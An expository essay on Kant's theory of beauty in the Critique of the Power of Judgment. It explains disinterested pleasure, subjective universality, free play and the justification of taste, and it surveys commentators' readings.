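# Kant on beauty: how a judgment based on feeling can claim everyone's agreement

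## What Kant means by a judgment of beauty

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) published the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* in 1790. Its first part deals with beauty and the sublime, and its second with purposes in nature. The first part centres on judgments that a particular thing, such as a rose, a building or a poem, is beautiful. Kant calls these "judgments of taste", but the plainer term "judgments of beauty" means the same. He holds that people base these judgments only on their own pleasure, that no rule could prove the judgments right, and that people nevertheless demand everyone's agreement.

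Kant had not planned to write the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, the last of his three *Critiques*, which followed one on knowledge (1781) and one on morality (1788). Paul Guyer, in his introduction to the Cambridge edition (2000), traces how late the idea for it came. In 1781 Kant still wrote that the attempt to bring beauty under principles of reason had failed, because the supposed rules of taste were only generalisations from experience. He often said in his lectures that people learn taste by living among others and noticing what pleases them, so a Robinson Crusoe could never learn it. Then, at the end of 1787, he announced in a letter that he had found an *a priori* principle for taste, one that does not depend on observing how people respond. Much of his description of beauty was by then more than ten years old. The new idea was that a person could have a right to other people's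 agreement before hearing from any of them.

English translations use different words for the same terms, which can confuse newcomers. J. C. Meredith's *The Critique of Judgement* has "delight" where Guyer and Eric Matthews's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* has "satisfaction"; other writers use "liking" or "pleasure". Meredith's "finality" is Guyer and Matthews's "purposiveness". Writers on Kant therefore often cite passages by section number (§), which is the same across editions.

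### The two views Kant opposed

Kant was arguing against two views of taste, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains. The British writers David Hume, Francis Hutcheson and Edmund Burke held that a judgment of taste expresses a feeling and contains no knowledge of the object. The Germans Alexander Baumgarten and Georg Friedrich Meier thought it was knowledge, gained when the senses perceive a property that the object really has.

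According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *18th Century German Aesthetics* (2007), the German view goes back to a 1684 paper by Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. He called knowledge "confused" when someone recognises a thing but cannot list the marks that distinguish it. His example was a painter who correctly sees that a picture is bad but can say only that it lacks something, "I know not what". Leibniz also held that pleasure is the feeling of a perfection, in oneself or in something else. Christian Wolff adopted both ideas and defined perfection as the agreement of a thing's many parts, as when the parts of a clock work together to show the right time. On this view, to find a building beautiful is to sense how well its parts fit together without being able to explain how they do.

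In §15 Kant rejects the view that beauty is perfection dimly perceived. If it were, beauty would differ from goodness only in clarity, and a difference in clarity does not make a different kind of judgment. An ordinary man who says that deceit is wrong understands his reasons less clearly than a philosopher does, but both rely on the same principles. A judgment of beauty would likewise be knowledge that better analysis could make clear, but Kant thinks it is not knowledge at all. He gives the example of someone walking in a forest who comes upon a patch of grass with trees standing round it in a circle. Unless the walker thinks of some use for the place, such as country dancing, its shape alone gives no idea of perfection.

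Both opposing views were more complex than this suggests. Baumgarten came to define beauty as the perfection of sensory knowledge, which means that part of the pleasure comes from using the senses and imagination. Meier thought art pleases most by stirring emotion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* points out that the British writers assumed a definite human nature, so their findings about beauty could hold for people generally, within limits. Kant's objection to them is therefore narrower than an objection to the view that any taste is as good as another. A common human nature might explain why people often like the same things, but it would not show that anyone who dislikes them ought to reconsider.

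### Feeling and concepts

Kant uses "aesthetic" to mean resting on feeling. When someone looks at a meadow, its green is part of what they perceive, but their pleasure in looking at it reflects only how the sight affects them and gives them no knowledge of the grass (§3). Someone can also recognize that a building is regular and suits its use without feeling anything. If they do take pleasure in looking at it, that pleasure adds nothing to what they know.

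For Kant, a concept is a general representation, such as "green" or "square", that works as a rule for classifying things. Ordinary perception needs two capacities. Imagination, in a wider sense than fantasy, gathers the scattered material of the senses into one whole, and understanding brings that whole under a concept. Together, they let a person see a green square. To explain beauty, Kant proposes that imagination and understanding can also fit each other without applying any particular concept. He calls this state free play, and he thinks people feel the fit as pleasure.

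### The agreeable, the good and the beautiful

Kant separates three ways of liking a thing. The agreeable is what merely pleases the senses, and Kant's example is wine from the Canaries. A man who calls the wine agreeable does not mind if a friend tells him to say instead that it is agreeable *to him* (§7). The same is true of colours and sounds. Violet seems soft and lovely to one person and dead to another, and some people like wind instruments while others like strings. Kant thinks it would be folly to argue about who is right.

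To call something good, by contrast, a person must know what sort of thing it is supposed to be, and so must have a concept of it. People distinguish the good from the agreeable even in everyday talk. They will say that a heavily spiced dish tastes agreeable but admit that it is not good, because of its later effects on them (§4).

Beauty fits neither description. Kant writes that it would be ridiculous for someone who prides himself on his taste to say that a building, a concert or a poem "is beautiful for me". If it pleases only him, he should not call it beautiful. Yet he needs no concept of what the thing should be to find it beautiful. Flowers and aimlessly intertwining lines, for example, please us even though they mean nothing.

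| | Rests on | Desire for the object | Claim on other people | Who can feel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Sensation | Yes | None | Animals as well as humans |
| Good | A concept of what the thing should be | Yes | Everyone should agree, for reasons one can state | Any rational being |
| Beautiful | Pleasure in contemplating the thing | No | Everyone should agree, though no concept backs the claim | Only beings both animal and rational, which means humans |

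The column on desire contains Kant's best-known claim about beauty, that the pleasure in it is disinterested. He calls pleasure in a thing's real existence "interest", and this pleasure is always connected with wanting the thing. Disinterested pleasure neither depends on a desire for the object nor produces one. Kant imagines being asked whether a palace is beautiful (§2). He might reply that he dislikes things made only for gaping at, or agree with the Iroquois chief who liked nothing in Paris better than its eating-houses. He might condemn, as Rousseau did, rulers who waste the people's labour on luxuries. He might add that on a desert island, with a comfortable hut, he would not bother to wish the palace into being. The question, however, is whether the mere sight of the palace pleases him, and none of these replies answers it, even if they are all true.

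An obvious objection is that people care whether beautiful things survive, and they buy paintings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers for Kant that the wish to own a painting is distinct from the judgment and comes after it. This works well against the suggestion that beauty *depends* on desire. It works less well as a defense of the claim that the pleasure produces no desire, since a pleasure that makes someone want the painting seems to have produced one. But in a note to §2, Kant says only that judgments of beauty do not *of themselves* set up an interest, and that having taste becomes interesting only in society. This leaves room for desires that have some further source.

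### The four moments

Kant arranges his analysis under four headings borrowed from logic (quality, quantity, relation and modality) and calls them "moments". The point just described, that the pleasure is disinterested, comes under quality.

Under the heading of quantity, Kant attributes subjective universality to judgments of beauty. Such a judgment claims to hold for everyone who judges, but the claim does not rest on classing the object under a concept. Each judgment concerns a single object. "This rose is beautiful" is a judgment of beauty, while "roses in general are beautiful" is a generalisation from many such judgments (§8). Kant tries to derive this universality from disinterestedness. He argues that a person who finds no private motive behind a pleasure must suppose that its source is something everyone shares (§6). Guyer objects that a pleasure can be free of desire and still be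 a quirk of one person. The objection seems right, so the claim to universality needs some other support.

Under the heading of relation, Kant discusses what commentators call "purposiveness without a purpose". The parts of a beautiful thing seem to belong together for some purpose, although the viewer has no purpose in mind. Kant contrasts a tulip with stone tools from ancient burial mounds, which have a hole as if for a handle. Even if nobody knows what the tools were for, everyone assumes that they had a purpose, so nobody takes the immediate pleasure in them that a tulip gives. Kant also ties beauty closely to form in these sections. He says that drawing is what matters in painting and that colours only add charm (§14). Guyer thinks nothing in Kant's premises justifies so narrow a view, and notes that Kant drops it when he discusses the fine arts.

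The last heading, modality, covers necessity. Someone who calls a thing beautiful thinks that everyone *ought* to take pleasure in it, which is different from predicting that they will. Kant calls this necessity "exemplary" because the judgment serves as an example of a universal rule that nobody can state (§18). He says the judgment presupposes a common sense, or *sensus communis*, by which he means a shared capacity to judge by feeling. This differs from practical good sense, which works with concepts (§20).

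### Free and adherent beauty

The account so far covers only pure judgments of beauty, and many are not pure. In §16 Kant distinguishes free beauty, which involves no concept of what the object ought to be, from adherent beauty (Meredith translates it as "dependent"), which does. A flower is a free beauty. Hardly anyone but a botanist knows what a flower is meant to be, and even a botanist, who knows it is the plant's reproductive organ, ignores this when judging its beauty. Parrots, hummingbirds, wallpaper patterns and all music without words are also free beauties. A church, a palace or a horse has adherent beauty, because people judge it partly by what it is for or what it should be. For example, Kant remarks that many ornaments would please the eye on a building if it were not a church.

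Kant thought the distinction between free and adherent beauty could end many quarrels between critics. One critic judges a building's shape alone, while another judges it as the shape of a church and accuses the first of bad taste, though both are judging correctly in their own way.

Most art is closer to adherent beauty, like that of a church, than to free beauty, like that of a flower. Kant says free beauties "represent nothing", whereas a portrait or a battle scene shows something, and viewers bring to it an idea of what that thing should be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant seems to treat all judgments about representational art as judgments of adherent beauty, which might suggest that his theory hardly applies to art. Scholars have resisted this conclusion. Henry Allison argues that a judgment of adherent beauty includes a pure judgment of beauty within a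 larger assessment that also depends on what kind of thing the object is.

If Allison is right, the theory does apply to paintings and poems, but it is harder to test on them. Two people who disagree about a portrait may disagree about its beauty or about what a portrait ought to do, and their verdicts alone will not show which.

### The puzzle

In §36, Kant asks how someone who judges only by their own pleasure, without waiting to hear what others think, can hold that everyone else should feel the same pleasure. He says in §30 that such a claim needs a "deduction", meaning an argument that whoever makes the claim has a right to it.

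Two questions call for different evidence. The first, whether people really demand that everyone agree with their judgments of beauty, is partly a matter of fact. Surveys can show whether people treat a disagreement about beauty as somebody's mistake. Experiments can test whether the pleasure of beauty needs thought, and whether the reasons people give for a verdict are what led them to it. Rating studies can measure how much people's verdicts agree, and statistical models fitted to the ratings can show how well the features of a work predict them.

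Whether people are entitled to demand everyone's agreement is a question for philosophical argument. Kant denies that counting opinions could settle it, because even complete unanimity about an object would not show that anyone ought to find it beautiful (§18). He does write that, to the extent that people in all eras and nations take pleasure in the same things, their agreement is a sign that taste has a root common to all human beings (§17). But he considers this sign weak, barely enough to support a conjecture.

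## What the demand for everyone's agreement says

To decide whether anyone is entitled to everyone's agreement about beauty, we first need to know what the person demanding it is claiming. Kant describes the demand several times, mainly in §§6–8 and §§18–22, and his wording varies. Someone who calls a rose beautiful might be predicting that others will like it, telling them that they ought to like it, or only saying that the pleasure has a source everyone shares. Commentators have defended all three readings, and on each, something different would show the speaker to be wrong.

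### One rose and all roses

A statement is usually called universal because of the things it covers. "Every rose is beautiful" is universal in this sense. In modern notation, which Kant did not have, it says:

∀x (x is a rose → x is beautiful)

Kant calls this objective or logical universality, since the statement covers everything that falls under the concept "rose". A judgment of beauty generalises over people instead. Someone who says of one particular rose, *r*, that it is beautiful makes a claim about every person *s*:

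∀s (s perceives r → s ought to take pleasure in r)

Kant calls this claim to everyone's agreement subjective universality. In §8 he says that a judgment of beauty does not apply to a whole class of objects, yet extends beauty "over the whole sphere of judging subjects", meaning that it claims the agreement of everyone who judges the object.

A judgment that holds for every object of a kind also holds for everyone who recognises an object as one of that kind, but the reverse is not true. Anyone who accepts that all roses are woody plants has to accept that this rose is one, whatever they feel about it. But if everyone ought to take pleasure in this rose, nothing follows about the rose next to it.

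Covering a single object is not enough to set judgments of beauty apart. "This rose is red" is also about one flower, and it also holds for everybody. It does so because "red" is a concept that people apply by the same rule. Four statements about roses show the differences:

| Statement | What it covers | Whose agreement the speaker claims | On what basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This rose smells agreeable" | One rose | Nobody's | A private sensation |
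| "This rose is red" | One rose | Everyone's | The concept "red" |
| "This rose is beautiful" | One rose | Everyone's | The speaker's own pleasure, without a concept |
| "Roses in general are beautiful" | Roses as a class | Everyone's | A comparison of many single judgments |

Kant calls the last statement a logical judgment founded on an aesthetic one, although it seems only to repeat the third for many roses. Suppose someone looks at one rose after another and judges each one beautiful. If they then compare the results and conclude that roses are beautiful, they are treating their earlier pleasures as evidence about a kind of flower. Someone who had never seen a rose could accept that conclusion on the first person's word and use it to guess that the next rose will please. Kant makes the same point about "All tulips are beautiful" in §33, where he says the understanding has turned a relation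 between an object and our taste into a predicate of things of a certain kind.

A generalisation of this sort may well be true, but one drab rose would make it false without contradicting any of the individual judgments it is based on. It also could not replace those judgments, because in a judgment of beauty the pleasure attaches to the thing as someone perceives it, not to a concept of the thing (§37).

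### The universal voice

People often agree about what is merely agreeable. In §7 Kant mentions a host who entertains so well that every guest enjoys the evening, and people say he has taste. The host relies on rules drawn from experience, which hold in general but have exceptions. Nobody thinks a guest who dislikes the food is mistaken.

Kant admits it is strange that people demand agreement about beauty even though others often reject their judgments, yet do not demand it about pleasures of the senses even when many people agree. People who quarrel over whether a building is beautiful do not doubt that a judgment of beauty can claim everyone's agreement. So a speaker who makes this demand cannot just be reporting how many others have agreed. Kant goes further and says that without the thought of everyone's agreement, nobody would use the word "beautiful" at all, and whatever pleased people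 without a concept would simply count as agreeable.

Kant calls this thought the "universal voice". People will not let arguments decide for them whether a dress, a house or a flower is beautiful. They want to see it with their own eyes, as if everything depended on sensation. Yet once they have looked and call it beautiful, they believe that they are speaking for everyone. Kant adds that the universal voice is "only an idea", meaning a thought that nothing in experience can fully match. Each person judges alone, without gathering other people's verdicts, but treats their own verdict as one that anybody could give.

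In §8, Kant writes that the judgment of beauty does not *postulate* everyone's agreement but only *imputes* it to them. (Guyer and Matthews translate "imputes" as "ascribes".) To postulate agreement is to treat it as settled, which requires reasons that anyone can follow. A geometer can do this for a theorem, because a doubter can work through the proof. Someone who calls a rose beautiful has no proof. They attribute the same response to everyone, as an instance of a rule, and look for confirmation in what others feel. They postulate only the universal voice, which is the possibility of a judgment that is based on feeling and holds for everyone. They may therefore be right that such judgments are possible but wrong about this rose.

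Kant divides the claim in a similar way in §37. I learn by experience that I look at this rose with pleasure, which is a fact about me. The further claim that the pleasure is valid for everyone goes beyond experience.

### Exemplary necessity

In sections 18 to 22, Kant restates the demand in terms of necessity. He begins with three ways pleasure can be related to perception. Pleasure is at least possible with any perception. If I call a thing agreeable, I say that it actually gives me pleasure, and if I call it beautiful, I say that it has a *necessary* relation to pleasure.

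He then rules out two familiar kinds of necessity. Theoretical necessity would let me know in advance that everyone will feel the pleasure. Practical necessity is the kind a moral law has, under which people absolutely must act in a certain way. That leaves exemplary necessity, in which the judgment is an example of a rule nobody can state. A judge deciding a case no statute covers is in a somewhat similar position, with no rule to cite, and still presents the decision as the one any court should have reached. The two cases differ because lawyers can later extract a rule from the precedent, while on Kant's view nobody can extract one from a judgment of beauty.

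Kant did not always separate how people ought to judge beauty from what they actually agree on. Williams (2025), in *Robert Clewis on Kant and Aesthetic Normativity*, discusses Clewis's account of Kant's early views, which combined laws of human sensibility with rules of taste that people reach through consensus about great works of art. By 1790 consensus no longer had that role, and in §22 Kant distinguishes the claim that everyone *ought* to agree from the claim that everyone *will*.

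That "ought" is conditional. Kant says in §19 that "we are suitors for agreement from every one else", because we have a ground that is common to all. He adds that we could count on this agreement if we were always sure that we had correctly brought the case under that ground, a step he calls "subsumption". The condition concerns the speaker, who may have misjudged the source of their own pleasure. If the speaker has judged correctly, other people still ought to agree.

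### How a sincere judgment can be wrong

Anyone who sincerely calls something "beautiful" intends to make a judgment of beauty, but they may not have made one. Kant thinks a person can check by setting aside everything in the pleasure that belongs to the agreeable or the good, and seeing what is left. Doing this would justify a claim on everyone's agreement, he says, but people often fail to do it and so make an "erroneous judgement of taste".

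One way to do this is to mistake charm for beauty (§39). Charm is the appeal of a sensation such as a colour or a tone. According to Kant, most people call the green of a lawn or the tone of a violin beautiful in itself, although both seem to be mere sensations and therefore only agreeable (§14). They enjoy the green, want nothing from the lawn, and sincerely conclude that everyone should enjoy it too, but their pleasure may depend on how their own eyes respond. Kant hedges the example, since pure colours and tones might have a form if they consist of regular vibrations whose pattern the mind takes in.

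Birdsong is a better example because listeners can discover their mistake. In a remark after §22, Kant says that a nightingale's song seems richer than human singing, but that the same notes sound quite tasteless when a person imitates them exactly. He suspects that listeners have confused their sympathy for a cheerful little animal with the beauty of its song. His reasoning works like an experiment in which the sound stays the same, the listener's belief about its source changes, and we see whether the pleasure remains. The result is not conclusive, since annoyance at being fooled might also spoil a pleasure that the sound alone had given. But it shows how someone could discover that they had judged wrongly without being given a proof that the song was ugly.

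Introspection may not be enough to find such errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute about whether the pleasure of beauty carries any sign of its source. Guyer thinks it does not, so a person has to work out the source by elimination, asking whether the senses or some desire could have produced the pleasure. Allison thinks the pleasure makes people aware of the free play itself. If Guyer is right, mistakes should be common, because people can easily overlook a cause.

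People can also overlook causes of their pleasure other than charm, such as their upbringing. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu studied what people of different classes read, watch and listen to, and concluded that taste follows social position. Feloj (2025), in *Kant on Aesthetic Community*, treats this as a direct challenge to the idea of a pure judgment of beauty. Someone who grew up around a certain kind of painting could call one beautiful with no thought of gain, even though the pleasure came largely from that upbringing. Kant's account doesn't rule this out. In §40 he advises people to set aside the accidental limits of their own standpoint by comparing their judgment with the possible judgments of others, but nobody knows all of those limits.

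People can be wrong about the source of their pleasure, but it is less clear whether someone who judges from the right source can still be wrong about the object. Sánchez Rodríguez (2025), in *The Rejection of the Concept of Good Taste in Kant’s Critique*, argues that they cannot. A judgment of beauty can fail to be pure, and the person may never know, just as Kant thinks nobody can be certain that duty alone moved them to a good action. But a pure judgment is neither true nor false. On this view, people claim to have "good taste" but nobody has it, so a disagreement between two people about a flower does not show that at least one of them lacks taste.

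A note to §38 supports this, since Kant says there that a mistake about purity affects only the application of the right to a particular case. But in the remark that follows, he says that subsumption "may easily prove fallacious", which suggests that there is something to get right. Getting it right might just mean judging purely. If the pleasure can come only from sensation, from a concept or from free play, a person who has excluded the first two is left with the third. But then a pure judgment would also be a correct one, and "neither true nor false" would be too strong. Sánchez Rodríguez avoids this result by denying that the judgment rests on an actual psychological relation between imagination and understanding, and holding that it refers only to an ideal of agreement, which no state of mind could satisfy or fail to satisfy. This is a serious drawback, because Kant's description of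 free play in §9, as an activity that people feel, reads much more like an account of something that happens in them than of an ideal.

### What kind of "ought"

When someone calls a rose beautiful, they demand that everyone who perceives it take pleasure in it. Much of the dispute is about what this demand means. It could mean that everyone who perceives the rose would take pleasure in it under ideal conditions, that they have a moral duty to, or that they ought to in some other sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys these readings.

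Guyer reads the claim as a prediction that everyone would share the pleasure in ideal circumstances. It would be false if someone gave the rose full attention, with no private interest, and still felt nothing, but a bored passer-by's indifference would not refute it. Guyer can point to §19, where Kant says that we could count on agreement if we were sure we had subsumed the case correctly. §22 is harder for him, because Kant says there that everyone ought to agree, not that everyone will. He could answer that Kant is rejecting a prediction about actual people, not one about ideal circumstances. Even so, a pure prediction does not explain why, as Kant says in §7, people *blame* those who judge differently and deny that they have taste. If I predict that everyone in a quiet room will hear a faint tone, and one person does not, I learn something about that person's hearing but have no reason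 to blame them.

Kenneth Rogerson reads the "ought" as moral. On his reading, others have a duty to appreciate the rose's beauty, and the claim would be false if a person could look at the rose, remain indifferent and neglect no duty. In §40 Kant does describe a feeling that people exact from everyone "as a sort of duty". But he says we could explain this *if* we could assume that being able to share a feeling already matters to us, and that the nature of the judgment does not entitle us to assume it. A more serious obstacle to Rogerson's reading is that Kant says outright in §18 that the necessity is not practical.

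The best passage for Rogerson is §59, where Kant says that beauty is the symbol of the morally good and that it pleases with a claim to everyone's assent only in this respect. In *Universality Without Normativity*, Harbin (2020) replies with Kant's own account of symbols. A hand mill can symbolise a despotic state because both grind down whatever they take in, though they are otherwise unlike. Similarly, beauty and moral goodness both concern everyone, but it does not follow that beauty gets its authority from the moral law. Harbin also uses a point on which Guyer and Allison agree, that taste can help prepare people for morality. It could hardly do so if people already needed a moral outlook to judge beauty. These arguments weaken the moral reading considerably, but the word "only" in §59 is still awkward for anyone who rejects that reading.

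Hannah Ginsborg, Allison and Brent Kalar hold versions of a third view, that the "ought" is a real norm but not a moral one. On this view, the speaker claims that pleasure is the appropriate response to this rose, and the claim would be false if indifference were just as appropriate. How many people actually feel the pleasure cannot by itself settle whether the claim is true. This view fits §18 better than its rivals do, because Kant there excludes both prediction and moral law but still insists on a necessity. It is hard, however, to say what sort of norm this is. People ought to believe what is true, or what the evidence supports, but on Kant's view a person who calls a rose beautiful attributes no property to it, so norms for belief do not obviously apply.

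As Harbin presents him, Allison answers that norms in Kant come from the conditions under which a mental capacity works properly. The moral law states the conditions for coherent practical reasoning, and the principle of taste likewise depends on the conditions for the capacity to judge. Harbin objects that the cases differ. Someone who cannot follow the moral law at all has a serious defect in practical reason, but someone who never notices beauty can still classify objects and judge competently in other ways. The objection seems right against any claim that people need taste to judge. But Allison makes the weaker claim that taste rests only indirectly on the conditions of knowledge and is not itself one of them.

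Ginsborg looks for the norm in how people acquire concepts. To learn "tree" from examples, a child apparently has to see that certain things belong together before having the concept that would explain why. Ginsborg thinks people can take their own way of perceiving things to be the way everyone ought to perceive them without having a rule for it, and that a judgment of beauty involves the same attitude. She calls this "primitive" normativity. *Aesthetic Normativity and Knowing How To Go On* uses Wittgenstein to defend the general idea that a response can be right or wrong even when it reflects no objective fact. Harbin objects to Ginsborg's view by imagining someone who forms concepts such as "tree" without difficulty but can never separate private preferences from shared pleasures, so that all their judgments of beauty are impure. This shows that people could have concepts without having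 taste. It does not refute Ginsborg's claim that a norm can exist without a rule one can state, which is the part of her view that matters most for the meaning of "ought".

On all these readings, the demand applies only to people who perceive the rose. Richard Moran and Katalin Makkai find hints in Kant of a stronger claim, that everyone ought to go and look at the rose because it deserves it. On this view, a person who never bothers to look fails to give the rose something it is owed. Moran illustrates this with the vow that Proust's narrator makes to the hawthorns in *In Search of Lost Time*. Kalar accepts part of the idea and separates a non-moral demand to feel pleasure in a given object from a moral demand to attend to it.

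The feeling that Moran and Makkai describe is familiar, but Kant's text gives it little support. In §9 Kant says that beauty is nothing apart from its relation to someone's feeling, which makes it hard to see how the rose could deserve anything on its own account. Moran himself thinks this prevents Kant from adopting the view. In §41 Kant writes that a man alone on a desert island would not look for flowers, and doesn't suggest that the man is failing them. That passage is about adornment, though, so it is only weak evidence.

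### Whether the demand is a norm at all

Harbin denies that judgments of beauty make any normative demand. On her reading, people who call the rose beautiful claim that their pleasure comes from capacities everyone shares, and they would be wrong if it came from something private. She grants that §7 is full of words such as "demand" and "blame", but argues that Kant is describing how people talk. In the same section, he says that people speak of beauty as if it were a property of things, which he plainly thinks is a mistake, so he may also be reporting the demand without endorsing it.

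She also notes that Kant does not use the language of demand in §38, where he argues that judgments of beauty are legitimate. This point depends partly on the translation. In the version she quotes, the pleasure can "rightly be expected of everyone", whereas in Meredith's we are warranted in "exacting" it. She also cites Kant's remark that an obligation to enjoyment is absurd, but he makes it while separating the agreeable from the good, so it proves little about beauty.

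Harbin's stronger argument is about norms in general. People can say what a rule of logic or morality requires and decide whether to follow it. Nobody can state the rule behind a judgment of beauty, even in principle, so nobody can decide to follow it. Nicholas Dunn replied that judgments of beauty must be normative because Kant's whole critical project requires it. Harbin's response, *Lawless Demand of Judgements of Taste* (2020), rejects that claim and the assumption that a mental capacity is following a norm whenever it works according to a principle. She is right that this assumption needs an argument, since digestion also works according to principles but doesn't follow norms.

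Even if Kant is only describing what people claim, they still claim that others "ought" to agree. Sánchez Rodríguez distinguishes between how people understand their own judgment when they make it and what a philosopher should say about it afterwards. Harbin's argument bears mainly on the second. She also keeps more of the norm than her title suggests. She wants to preserve the idea that we *should* all judge alike, and says that when others disagree we wonder whether they are paying attention, which is a mild criticism of them. Harbin is right that there is no norm here if a norm has to be a rule that people can state and choose to follow, but her own account contains one if it is enough that some responses are fitting and others fall short. Kant's text requires only a norm in this weaker sense, and in that sense the non-moral reading is the most convincing.

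Feloj weakens the demand further. In her view, the "should" expresses a condition under which agreement is possible, and showing that universal agreement is possible gives nobody the right to compel others to agree. She connects this with a question Kant leaves open in §22, whether common sense is a natural capacity or an ideal that people still have to bring about. Feloj favours the ideal. For her, the community of people who share their feelings does not yet exist, and anyone who judges something beautiful anticipates it. On this reading, it is hard to say what would make the claim to everyone's agreement false, because an ideal is not false when people fall short of it. At most, one could fault the speaker for not trying to judge from everyone's standpoint. The choice also affects what disagreement means. A person who sees no beauty in the rose has failed to use common sense properly if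 it is a capacity everyone already has, but has only declined to join in a shared feeling if it is still an ideal.

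## The argument that the demand is justified

Anyone who calls a rose beautiful demands everyone's agreement, and Kant thinks the demand is justified. He argues for this in §9, again in §21, and officially in §38. All three versions start from free play, the state in which imagination and understanding fit each other without applying any particular concept. Kant then tries to connect free play with the ability to know things and tell each other about them, which people obviously share.

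### An example of free play

Suppose someone walks up to an iron gate covered in scrollwork. Their imagination gathers the dark lines and the gaps between them into one whole, and their understanding brings that whole under the concept "gate". Using this concept as a rule, they take the bars to belong to one object and the bushes behind them to others, and they expect the gate to swing open. Once they see that it is a gate and that it is shut, they have little reason to keep looking.

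Now suppose they stop and look at the scrollwork. One curve leads into a tighter one, which uncoils the other way and meets its mirror image in the middle. They begin to anticipate where the next line will go, and it goes either there or somewhere else that fits just as well. The lines seem to follow a rule, but the person is not applying one. The words "spiral" and "symmetrical" describe the pattern, but they could describe a dull gate equally well. No classification ends the looking, so the person keeps looking and enjoys it.

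Kant mentions intertwining lines like these in §4, where he says the pleasure depends on reflection that leads to "some sort of concept", without settling which. In §35 he writes that the imagination is free because it "schematizes without a concept". To schematize is to arrange what the senses provide so that a concept can apply to it. The imagination arranges the scrollwork's lines in this way as usual, but we apply no particular concept to them.

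It is hard to see how imagination could work in a rule-governed way without following any rule in particular, and Kant explains it mostly in metaphors. Guyer sorts the attempts to make sense of it into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes:

- On *precognitive* readings, free play stops short of knowledge. The person takes in the curves and holds them together, but does not go on to recognise them as anything.
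- On *multicognitive* readings, they try out many concepts without settling on one. The scrollwork looks like a vine, then like waves, then like handwriting.
- On *metacognitive* readings, they know quite well that they are looking at a gate, and they also find a unity in the lines that goes beyond anything needed to recognise it.

Guyer held a precognitive view of free play in 1979 and had moved to a metacognitive one by 2006. The later view fits ordinary experience better, since people who find a rose beautiful usually know that it is a rose. But it makes Kant's argument harder to defend. On the earlier view, free play is a stage in all knowing, so everyone must go through it. The later view treats free play as something extra, so Kant has to explain why everyone should have it when they look at the same object.

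### The argument in steps

Leaving aside some differences between the three versions, the argument runs as follows:

1. The pleasure in a pure judgment of beauty comes from free play, and not from sensation, desire or a concept.
2. In free play, imagination and understanding fit each other. Nobody can know any object unless these two capacities fit each other.
3. People can share what they know. If I see that a tile is green and square, I may expect others to see that too.
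4. People could not share knowledge unless they also shared whatever knowledge requires. So the relation between imagination and understanding that knowledge requires must be the same in everyone.
5. Therefore, someone who feels the pleasure of free play may expect it of everyone else who perceives the object.

In §35, Kant supports the first step by elimination. Concepts give a judgment its content, and a judgment of beauty does not rest on any concept of the object. This leaves only the bare activity of judging, in which imagination and understanding work together. In §9, he also concludes that the state of mind behind a judgment of beauty can only be free play. Palmer (2008), in *A Universality Not Based on Concepts*, points out that this conclusion does not strictly follow, because Kant has not ruled out other candidates. She thinks he is better read as offering an explanation. If judgments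 of beauty do claim everyone's agreement without a concept, free play would explain how they can.

The second step is weaker than it looks. I can know that the thing in front of me is a gate only if what my imagination has put together fits the concept "gate". Kant infers that the two capacities involved, imagination and understanding, must themselves fit each other. Rind (2002), in *Can Kant's Deduction of Judgments of Taste Be Saved?*, objects that Kant gives no reason to think there is any fit beyond the one between a particular perception and a particular concept. Similarly, if a key fits a lock, it does not follow that there is some further fit between keys and locks in general.

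In the third step, Kant says in §21 that if people could not share knowledge, it would be a mere play of ideas in each person's head, as sceptics claim. Guyer disputes that answering the sceptic requires this premise. Still, the step is easy to grant, since people do manage to tell each other that tiles are green and square.

In a footnote to §38, Kant says the argument needs only two assumptions. The first is that knowledge involves the same relation between imagination and understanding in all human beings. The second is that the person judging has responded only to this relation, without mixing in sensations or concepts of the object. Someone who is mistaken about the second has misapplied the right to everyone's agreement in that case, but the right itself remains.

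### Common sense

In §21 Kant argues that we have reason to assume a common sense, the shared capacity to judge by feeling. He reasons that if people can share knowledge, they can also share the state of mind that knowledge requires and the feeling of that state. He adds that this conclusion does not depend on psychological observation.

Making a capacity for feeling a condition of knowledge is odd, since nobody needs to feel pleasure to find out whether a tile is square. Papp, in *Matters of Taste*, notes that the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where Kant set out the conditions of knowledge, contains no hint of such a requirement. Allison answers that there are two kinds of common sense, one for knowledge and one for beauty. Kant does distinguish two in a footnote to §40, where he calls taste an aesthetic common sense and ordinary human understanding a logical one. But if they are separate capacities,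 an argument that knowledge requires the logical one does not show that anybody has the aesthetic one.

Sethi (2019), in *Two Feelings in the Beautiful*, offers a way to keep a single common sense. On her reading, people feel the harmony of imagination and understanding, and pleasure comes only from taking that feeling to be one everyone can share. Because the feeling of harmony is not itself a pleasure, it could more plausibly play a part in knowledge, and Sethi thinks it helps people acquire concepts. Guyer considers common sense an unnecessary step, because in §38 Kant argues directly from what knowledge requires to the pleasure.

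### Whether the pleasure or the judging comes first

Kant asks in §9 whether, in a judgment of beauty, the pleasure comes before or after the judging of the object, and he calls the answer the key to the critique of taste. He answers that the judging comes first, because otherwise the pleasure would be a private sensation, like the taste of wine, and nobody could demand it of others. Yet he also holds that people judge a thing beautiful *because* of their pleasure, which seems to put the pleasure first.

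Guyer removes the conflict by separating two acts. First, the person contemplates the gate, and the free play of their imagination and understanding causes pleasure. Then they reflect on that pleasure, conclude that it came from free play, and claim that everyone should share it. Only the second act is the judgment that the gate is beautiful. But in §9 Kant says that the pleasure is a *consequence* of the fact that others can share the state of mind, whereas on Guyer's account the person considers whether others can share that state of mind only after feeling the pleasure. Guyer therefore sets Kant's sentence aside as a remnant of an earlier theory.

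Ginsborg keeps the sentence and recognises only one act. On her reading, judging the gate beautiful means taking one's present state of mind to be the one everybody ought to have towards it, and one is conscious of this judgment as pleasure. Allison credits this reading with being simpler than Guyer's and with making sense of the text as it stands, but he finds a judgment that is only about its own validity inherently implausible. The worry seems fair, since it is unclear what the person is claiming to be valid. Palmer takes a middle course, treating free play and the pleasure as two aspects of one state of mind.

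The argument for the right to demand agreement is easier to follow on Guyer's reading, where free play causes a pleasure and Kant has to show that the same object will have the same effect on other people. On Ginsborg's reading, the demand is already part of the pleasure, but this alone does not justify it, because a person can sincerely take their response to be the one everybody ought to have and be wrong.

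### The dilemma

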